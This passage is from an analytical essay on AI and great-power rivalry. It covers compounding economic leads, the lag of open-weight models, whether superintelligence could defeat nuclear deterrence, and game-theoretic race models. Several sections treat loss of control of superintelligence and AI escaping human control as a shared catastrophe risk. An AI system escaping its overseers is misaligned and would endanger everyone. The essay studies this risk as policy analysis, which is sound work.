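The threshold would stay at 0.50 under exponential growth, no matter how far ahead A looked. But under hyperbolic growth, even a government that cared only slightly about its relative position might refuse a deal that would nearly triple its future wealth.

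### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The first objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade extensively grow partly as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure presumably assumes an eightfold rise in American output relative to the rest of the world's, since a share of one quarter cannot rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

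No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, so a leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild much of that supply chain. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy could double every year, it would recover in about 19 months. At 3% growth, recovery would take 37 years. A leader could also separate from its partners gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

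This reply depends on all states losing the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and loses two thirds of its production, while the others, who keep the chip factories, lose only one third of theirs. The leader's share falls to 43%, and it can no longer outgrow them.

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by sale, copying, imitation or theft. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to invent, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI methods have spread this way too. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Chips, phones and robots are also hard to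 keep from a rival, because it needs only a few of them to take apart.

The leading country's own companies would spread the technology too. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies could therefore earn a great deal by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots. If the American companies competed with one another, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

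A government that wanted to stop AI from diffusing to other countries would have to keep blocking many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. Davidson thinks a group of allies is most likely to make that effort, by extending the existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also do it.

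Such a leader would give up absolute gains for relative ones. Suppose the leader's economy is 120 and the follower's is 80, and selling robot designs would add 10 to the leader's economy and 20 to the follower's. The sale would reduce the leader's advantage from 50% to 30%. As in the 50/100 deal, refusing makes sense only if the leader's ψ is above 0.5. Whether an AI lead compounds may therefore depend partly on how much the leader minds its rival's gains. If so, measuring the technology alone may not settle the dispute between neorealists and neoliberals.

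Davidson also considers whether outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and decide not to start. But a shared ideology could hold the group together, and a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. This objection is therefore stronger against an alliance than against a single country.

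Even a lead that would eventually fade could have permanent effects. When technology reaches its limits, the leader stops growing and other countries can catch up. But Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90% of world output when it became possible to capture the rest of that energy, it might claim 90% of it, and its rivals could never catch up by copying its technology.

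### A model of compounding leads

Davidson leaves diffusion out of the curve and considers it separately. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts both in one model. The title is RAND's term for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower cannot contest it. Whether a lead qualifies depends on its trajectory rather than its current size.

The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions also track a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories. These gaps affect one another. Better AI is worth using in more places, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use. Meanwhile, the follower's copying and investment tend to shrink each gap.

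When hardware is plentiful, the main equations reduce to two (in simpler notation than Sytsma's). Q is the gap in quality and D is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale:

Rate of change of Q = βD − aQ

Rate of change of D = ρQ − bD

Here β is how much wider use improves quality, ρ is how much better quality widens use, and a and b are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would fade by themselves. Even if both gaps would fade, the lead grows when βρ is greater than ab. Suppose the leader is 22% ahead in both quality and use, and a and b are both 0.2. After ten years, its lead in each falls to about 8% if β and ρ are both 0.1, but rises to about 72% if they are both 0.3. So a lead can compound even when the follower is steadily copying the leader's technology.

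If a is negative, a gap in quality widens by itself, so the lead always grows. This could happen if better AI sped up the leader's research into still better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader, because the leader can't use more AI than its chips and data centres can run. But the shortage can also protect the lead if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford, which keeps the follower short of hardware for longer.

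Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma used Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

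| Head start | Investment responds | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About 79% of all runs ended in decisive economic advantage, and about 51% reached a hundredfold gap in income. A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead grew, but made an extreme gap more likely. Where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A lead classed as "decisive" can therefore be small enough that many governments would tolerate it for a generation.

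### What the simulations assume

These shares depend on ranges that Sytsma assumed, so they are not probabilities. The most important range is for the rate at which a gap in quality widens or shrinks by itself, which Sytsma varied evenly from −0.30 (a fairly fast fade) to 0.50 (an intelligence explosion). In this model, any positive rate makes the lead grow, whatever the other settings. Five eighths of the range is positive, so about 62% of the runs were bound to diverge. A little under half of the remaining runs also diverged.

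The extreme outcomes depend even more on this assumption. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and two reached it through the feedback between quality and use alone. The range implies that about 2,500 runs had a positive value. If so, more than three quarters of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest.

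The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumed that automating research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed after others copied its advances. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1 and fewer runs would diverge. The ranges for β and ρ, from 0 to 1, are not based on any historical data.

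The model also keeps the rate of catching up constant as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster when they have more to copy, which could turn endless divergence into a very large but stable gap. The model's two economies don't trade goods with each other, so it leaves out the sales that Davidson expects to spread much of the technology.

The model shows that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, and that diffusion does not automatically prevent it. This contradicts the common assumption that followers always catch up eventually, but the model doesn't give governments an estimate of how likely either outcome is.

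### Acting before the gap grows

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The next table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

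| Policy | Strength | Prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked better when it began earlier. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it started early enough, but the success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, which seems right for an intelligence explosion. But without one, strong denial worked almost equally well across the earlier starting points, and the difference between weak and strong denial was very large. Those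 results come from only about 80 runs.

The simulations leave out how the follower would impose such a policy on a country with five times its income, and what harm the follower might suffer from trying. It would need to control something the leader could not easily replace, such as a step in making chips. Still, a follower that believed the results would have a strong reason to act while the gap was small, and so to object to modest relative gains by the leader that it could otherwise ignore.

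### How quickly followers copy AI

The best evidence on AI diffusion comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their lag behind the best closed models is a rough guide to how long a lead in AI software lasts. It also roughly indicates China's position, since the strongest open models are Chinese, although some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American.

Open models now lag the frontier by a few months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the group found an average of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026,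 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Public tests may make followers look closer than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. The lag is also longer in hacking, which matters more to a rival government than essay writing does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts that lag at six to seven months.

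These figures fit Davidson's expectation that AI will spread quickly unless somebody stops it. One cause of this spread is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a company could largely prevent it by keeping its best systems to itself. The short lag therefore reflects the leaders' current decision to sell access to most of their models, which they could reverse.

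A lag can also be short without shrinking. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep getting better at more valuable tasks. On Davidson's curve, a follower that stayed 93 days behind would be only about 6% smaller than the leader when the leader was growing at 25% a year. The leader would be twice the follower's size only when its growth rate reached nearly 400% a year.

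But a country's economy can lag further behind than its best model does. Sytsma's distinction between quality and hardware helps explain why. A follower can download a model in an afternoon, but it still needs data centres to run millions of copies and factories in which those copies could direct robots. We can therefore learn a lot about the gap in quality from the evidence on open models, but much less about the gaps in use and hardware.

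### Countries that adopt AI late

Late adoption can widen a gap even if the follower eventually uses the technology as fully as the leader. By rough estimates, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though industrial technology reached Mali long ago. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they once did, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened.

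Suppose AI raises the leading country's growth rate to a new, steady level, and the follower gets the same boost some years later. The leader pulls ahead until the follower's growth rate rises too. After that, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays constant. The table shows the total increase in that ratio, assuming continuous compounding.

| Extra growth from AI, in percentage points a year | Follower six months late | One year late | Ten years late |
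|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 times | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 1.11 times | 1.22 times | 7.4 times |
| 100 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |

In this case the lead grows for a while and then stays at its new size. With a short delay and moderate growth, the follower loses little relative to the leader. With a long delay, it could lose almost all of its relative position, even while becoming far richer.

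Poor countries are likely to face the longer delays, because robots are expensive, save less money where wages are low, and need reliable electricity and skilled managers. China already has both, along with a large manufacturing industry, so its delay behind the United States should be much closer to six months or a year than to ten years. It might even put AI to work in factories before the United States does.

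The delay might not stay constant as growth speeds up, though. If engineers need a year to take apart a new machine and copy it, they fall only slightly behind when machines improve slowly. But if the leader's AI is redesigning the machine every week, the copy will be obsolete by the time they finish it. Followers can use AI for copying too, and copying a working product is easier than inventing it. A follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's therefore has a fair chance of keeping up, while one without such AI is in a much worse position. So the present lag of a few months is reassuring for China only if the leader's research can't become vastly faster in that time.

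### Deciding without knowing

A government may not be able to tell in time whether an early lead will fade or grow. In Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, leads that later fade and leads that later explode follow the same path while the head start lasts. Sytsma recommends watching the feedback itself, such as how fast the leader is putting AI to use and how much of its income it spends on hardware. These are reasonable indicators, but a rival can hide its research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

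Even a small chance that B's lead will compound can then change whether A should accept the 50/100 deal. Suppose A looks 19 years ahead and sees a 90% chance of ordinary growth at 5% a year and a 10% chance of hyperbolic growth. If A weighs the two outcomes by their probabilities, it should sign only if its ψ is below about 0.24, compared with 0.50 if ordinary growth were certain. With a ψ between those values, A should refuse even though it thinks B's lead probably won't compound.

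## What a state would lose by coming second

A compounding lead by B would matter much less to A if B could not use it against A. The worst danger is that B could conquer A, or force it to obey by threatening conquest. For the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, this danger depends largely on whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

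### The case for military dominance

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a state that came second could fall far behind militarily. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. Robots would then build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

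His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If research ran ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would be as great an advantage as the coalition's was.

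At that pace, a 93-day lead, equal to the lag of the best open Chinese model in December 2026, would amount to only about two and a half years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. In that time, one side's AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and might then disable the other side's forces by hacking alone.

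But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy its enemy's cities, so Aschenbrenner also has to show that superintelligence could disarm such a state. He suggests that better sensors could find the state's submarines and mobile launchers, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. He adds that factories run by robots could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through.

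### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

James Fearon, whose 1996 model dealt with gradual concessions, rejects this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points out that states once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step, so a weak state can now deter a strong one. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7% as many people as the United States and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon therefore doubts that wealth from AI would let one nuclear state conquer another.

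To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed the follower's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If the follower had 200 weapons and the leader had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the leader would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, it would have an 18% chance of missing at least one, and could lose a city.

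The follower could also make the task harder without advanced AI of its own. It could deploy decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and choose its moves at random so that no computer could predict them. If sensors could track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively. Missiles that change course unpredictably could get past a missile defence, and smugglers could bring in a bomb without a missile.

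The weakest point in this argument is its assumption that the weapons would fail independently. A successful attack on the command system could disable all 200 together. Fearon expects the effect would be temporary, and thinks stricter isolation of the command system would make such an attack less likely to work. He accepts that AI able to control the minds of a country's commanders could defeat these precautions, but considers that fanciful.

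Fearon's conclusion also covers fewer cases than it may seem to. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. When its own survival is at stake, the follower can outbid a much stronger leader. It may not want to take that risk over a minor piece of territory, so the leader could still win such disputes through its advantage in AI. A state without nuclear weapons cannot bid at all unless an ally bids for it.

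### Doubts about both arguments

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced by either side. Fearon says nobody can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being unlikely. They add that people judging whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans would defeat them. That ignorance is also a reason to be cautious about predicting dominance.

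They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then impose safety rules on everyone else. The plan depends on China not attacking before the United States has superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government with tolerable losses. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

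A state may not have time to take Fearon's precautions. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the research would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the earlier pace. Before its first deployment, the last of the twelve missile submarines in the US Navy's planned Columbia class would face sensors fifty years more advanced than those expected at its retirement. The United States could add decoys faster than it could build new submarines, but might still fall behind for a while.

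Fearon's argument therefore seems strong when the lead is a few months and much less certain when the lead is large and growing quickly. None of the senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident that they could predict the effects of AI.

If deterrence holds, war is too costly for B, and by Powell's reasoning A can judge most deals by its own gain. If deterrence fails, A's survival depends on B's restraint. Suppose A's positional weight, ψ, would be 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If A sees a 20% chance that deterrence will fail, its average ψ is 0.26 and it should sign the 50/100 deal. If it sees a 60% chance, the average is 0.58 and it should refuse. (A government that dreads conquest more than these weights imply would refuse sooner.)

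A's fears could cause trouble even if they were wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that wrongly expected a first strike might be quick to use its own weapons in a crisis. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that overcoming nuclear deterrence would be hard even with superintelligence. But Delaney also estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Overall, Delaney sees about a 25% chance that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, delays American AI by at least six months.

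Delaney also notes that a dominant leader might leave its rival alone, because even a war it could win would harm it. But the follower can't rely on this, since the leader could change its mind. The pace of AI progress may matter more when the follower decides whether to attack. According to Pruet and colleagues, a follower that sees AI improve gradually has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from a war than from waiting. If it expects a sudden and decisive jump, attacking early looks more attractive.

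### When racing endangers both states

The leader could also lose control of its own AI, which would endanger both the leader and the follower. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, a race makes both war and a loss of control more likely.

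*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, contains a model that weighs this shared danger against the desire to win. Two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Their choices depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead at the start. It is 0 if the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the first state to reach superintelligence would be than the second. It runs from 0 to 1.
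- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a loss of control would be for each state.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far chance can outweigh the capability gap.

If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. W, the difference between winning and losing, measures the relative stake, and C measures the common stake. If W and C are both 1, loss of control is worse than defeat by the same amount that defeat is worse than victory.

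Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues based this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure is an estimate based on opinions, so other values are worth trying.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

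P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

An outcome is stable if neither state would do better by changing its own choice. A mutual pause is stable if C is at least

(W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))P − 1

and a mutual race is stable as long as C is below

(0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − P) − 1

The first condition concerns the follower, which has more reason to break a pause, and the second concerns the leader, which has more reason to leave a race. The table applies the formulas to five cases.

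| Case | Δ | W | σ | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Mutual race is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Small capability gap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Larger capability gap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

For the equal states in the first row, a C below 1.6 leads to what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, where both states race because they fear defeat more than losing control. A C between 1.6 and 8.9 leads to Trust, where each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise. A C above 8.9 leads to Safe Harmony, where both pause because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.

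In the last row, a fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The follower races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

States move away from Preemption when losing control would do more harm (a higher C) or when the winner's advantage is smaller (a lower W). If C is 1, equal states race when W is 1 but can sustain a pause when W is 0.7. Fearon's argument matters here because W should be lower if the second state would remain secure. When W is 0.4, equal states can sustain a pause at almost any C. But a mutual race also remains stable until C reaches about 2.9, so they might still race because neither trusts the other.

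In the table, a small capability gap makes a pause harder to sustain than exact equality does, although Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with states that are nearly level. Racing against a rival that has paused raises an equal state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, a gain of 32 points. With the small gap, it raises the follower's chance from 27% to 62%, a gain of 35 points. With the larger gap, the leader is also more willing to pause alone, which makes Subversion possible.

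More uncertainty (σ) makes a pause easier because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one state always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one. They describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doubt would need a separate term.

Raising the assumed 15% risk from racing lets equal states sustain a pause at a lower C, but it also keeps a mutual race stable up to a higher C. At a 5% risk, they can sustain a pause once C exceeds 2.9, and a mutual race remains stable until C reaches 5.2. At 30%, those thresholds are 0.6 and 21. The second threshold rises because the model assumes that taking more risk makes a state faster. A cautious state is then less likely to beat a reckless rival, so pausing is less likely to prevent a catastrophe. In reality, a state could be careless without gaining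 much speed.

### Two other models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use a simpler model. Two equal countries each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one. Let F be what the first to build advanced AI gets, S what the second gets, and x the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

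(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

If F is 100, S is 40 and x is 0.2, the left side is 18. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 25, a careful pace is also stable, provided each country expects the other to keep to it.

Only the difference between F and S affects the choice, so adding the same amount to both prizes changes nothing, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if AI multiplied both prizes by ten, the left side would rise to 180, and a shared loss of 25 would no longer restrain the states. So abundance reduces the motive to race only if it narrows the difference between first and second place, or if the shared danger grows along with the prizes.

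In RAND's model, a state cannot avoid the harm by being cautious while its rival accelerates, so it always does better to match an accelerating rival. The model therefore has no Safe Harmony. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a cautious state might still win, and its win would prevent the catastrophe. That assumption seems reasonable if the first superintelligence could stop anyone from building a dangerous one later. Otherwise, a cautious winner could still be harmed by a careless loser's AI.

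Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds advanced AI. A careful pace is easier to sustain if it has a higher payoff in the meantime and the breakthrough still seems far off. Suppose the prize term is 18, the shared cost is 10, and each country sticks to one pace until the breakthrough. If each round has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, the payoff per round must be about 0.9 higher for being careful than for accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must be 8 higher. An agreement that worked for years could therefore collapse as the breakthrough approached. Companies that develop AI faster also tend to have better products to sell, so being careful may not have the higher payoff. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions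 for cooperation.

Development continues under both Roussel and colleagues' pause and RAND's careful pace, so one state still comes second. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), assumes instead that nobody builds superintelligence if both states pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and a pause is worth 0. Breaking the pause makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. How bad it is to lose does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses during a pause.

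The more a state would lose by coming second, the more it must trust its rival to pause. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and coming second means a loss of 1, a state should pause if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If the loss is 5, it must be at least 71% sure. So even when both states would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, they can end up racing if each would fall far behind the other by losing.

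### Whether states agree about the danger

RAND's report and the paper by Roussel and colleagues assume that the two states see the danger in the same way, though both acknowledge that this may be wrong. Suppose the states are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, but A thinks C is 5 and B thinks it is 1. B will race whatever A does. A would keep to a mutual pause, but it will race if it expects B to. If A thinks C is 10, it will pause even though B races. The more worried state can therefore lose the race without preventing the danger.

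To cooperate, both states must be worried about the dangers of AI, and each must know that the other is. But either may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the danger to get it to slow down. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared understanding of the risks and a way to verify what each side is doing.

Roussel and colleagues think that concern about losing control is growing. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is evidence about public opinion and diplomatic language, but the C in the model belongs to the people who decide whether to race. A president who faces an election in a year may care more about looking weak than about a disaster that might happen under a successor. Roussel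 and colleagues leave out domestic politics but agree that it could change the result.

A state that believes AI could escape human control can make itself safer by helping its rival avoid that danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state has a similar reason to share a method for controlling AI, unless the method would also make its rival's military AI more useful.

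### Leaders who prefer ruin to defeat

Perhaps leaders would understand the danger and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", meaning that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. In an AI race, officials with similar views might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

Officials might make that choice even if they think ruin is far worse than defeat. If two equal states race, each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely, a 42.5% chance of losing safely and a 15% chance of catastrophe. When W is 1, this gamble is better than certain defeat as long as C is below about 2.8. The risk would have to be higher, or the catastrophe worse, for certain defeat to be the better choice.

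A state that cares strongly about its relative position can even prefer shared ruin to defeat. Suppose a catastrophe would cost A and B 1,000 each, while a defeat would cost A 500 and bring B 500. The table shows the value of each outcome to A, calculated as v − ψw, or A's own gain minus ψ times B's.

| A's positional weight, ψ | Value of shared ruin | Value of defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | −500 |
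| 0.5 | −500 | −750 |
| 0.9 | −100 | −950 |

Above a ψ of one third, A prefers ruin, because B's losses count in its favour.

This result conflicts with the neorealist reason for caring about position. Neorealists say that states watch their rivals' power to survive, but A gains no security from B's destruction if A is destroyed too. A state that cares about relative gains only to survive should therefore stop counting B's losses as a benefit once its own survival is at risk. A state could still choose ruin over defeat if it expected defeat to destroy it anyway, or if its leaders cared more about an ideology or their own rule than about their country.

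It would be hard to tell in advance which leaders would really make that choice. In a crisis of the kind Fearon compares to an auction, a state gains by appearing ready to accept ruin, so leaders have a reason to say they would accept it even if they wouldn't. But a rival that believed them would no longer expect a shared danger to restrain those leaders, and might decide to race as well.

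## What trade, technology disputes and experiments show about relative gains

Leaders can exaggerate what they would risk to avoid defeat, so their words are weak evidence of how much they care about relative gains. Political scientists have mostly studied governments' actions instead, especially in trade, where deals are common and records are good.

### The Tokyo Round codes

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested the realist argument on the Tokyo Round, trade negotiations that ended in 1979. The round produced codes on non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and purchasing rules that can keep out imports. He examined how well these codes worked between 1980 and 1987 by looking at compliance, dispute settlement and the writing of further rules.

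This was a hard test for realism because neoliberals would expect the main parties, the United States and the European Community, to cooperate well. They were mostly military allies and expected to trade with each other for decades. Grieco found that some codes, such as the one on customs valuation, worked much better than those on government purchasing and technical standards. He attributed the failures largely to European fears that the United States would gain more from stronger rules.

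Fear of cheating might explain part of this pattern too. An inspector can more easily check how a customs officer valued a shipment than why a ministry chose a domestic supplier. Lobbying is another possible cause, because European governments bought telephone exchanges and power stations from national firms that wanted to keep the orders. It is also unclear what danger the Europeans would have been guarding against, since the United States was helping to defend most of them.

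Grieco could study only codes that governments had already accepted. Governments may never accept the deals with the most unequal gains, so a sample of existing agreements could understate how often concerns about relative gains prevent cooperation.

### American disputes with Japan

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) compared three disputes in which American officials worried that Japan's industrial policy was helping it overtake the United States. Japan was an ally, but many Americans in the late 1980s saw it as their main economic rival.

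The aircraft dispute was over the FSX, a fighter that the United States and Japan had agreed to develop together from the American F-16. Critics feared that Japan would use what it learned to build up its aircraft industry. The Bush administration reopened the deal in 1989, secured about 40% of the production work for American firms and restricted Japan's access to flight-control software. In satellites, the United States threatened trade sanctions until Japan agreed to open its government purchasing to foreign suppliers. In high-definition television, American electronics firms asked for federal support to catch up with Japan, but the administration refused.

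Mastanduno found concern about relative gains in all three cases, but that concern shaped policy much more in aircraft and satellites than in television, where officials objected to government support for a particular industry. So even when officials worry about a rival's progress, their economic beliefs and institutions can stop them from acting.

The software restriction is better evidence than the satellite agreement that the American government cared about its relative position. Opening Japan's market gave American firms new customers, which a government that cared only about absolute gains would also want. Withholding software brought in no new sales, but it may have protected American firms' future aircraft sales, in which case the motive was long-term income.

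### What a refusal can prove

Liberman made this criticism of earlier studies in general, arguing that they had confused policies meant to protect security with policies meant to increase prosperity. The same confusion can arise in the 50/100 deal. Suppose A has a positional weight of zero but expects B's firms to use the deal to take over a market that would have earned A 60. A's net gain is then 50 − 60, or −10, so it should refuse. An observer who counted only the immediate gains would wrongly conclude that A was sacrificing 50 to hold B back.

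A might also refuse because it hopes for better terms. Suppose that by holding out, A gets either an even split of 75 or nothing. If its chance of getting the even split is more than two-thirds, refusing is worth more than 50 to it on average. The next table lists the main explanations for a refusal and what might change A's mind in each case.

| Why A refuses | What might persuade A to sign |
|---|---|
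| It fears what B will do with a larger gain | Limits on B's gain, or on its military use |
| It expects to lose future markets | A guaranteed share of those markets |
| An industry at home would lose | Compensation for that industry |
| It hopes for better terms | Proof that B will not offer more |
| It expects B to cheat | Inspections |

Cutting B's gain from 100 to 50 and giving A nothing extra would be a more informative test than transferring 25 from B to A. A transfer might reassure a state that feared B, but it might also satisfy a state holding out for a better deal or pay off an industry. If A signed after the cut alone, it must have minded B's gain, either directly or because of its later effects on A. One would still have to repeat the test with a harmless partner to tell fear from envy or a sense of fairness.

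Such tests are rare in history, but comparing how a state deals with different partners can help. In the 1990s, Japan guarded its economic position more carefully against the United States, its main military ally, than against China, whose largest trading partner it had become. Fear of attack should have led Japan to do the opposite, so competition in advanced industries explains its behaviour better.

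### Trade with allies and enemies

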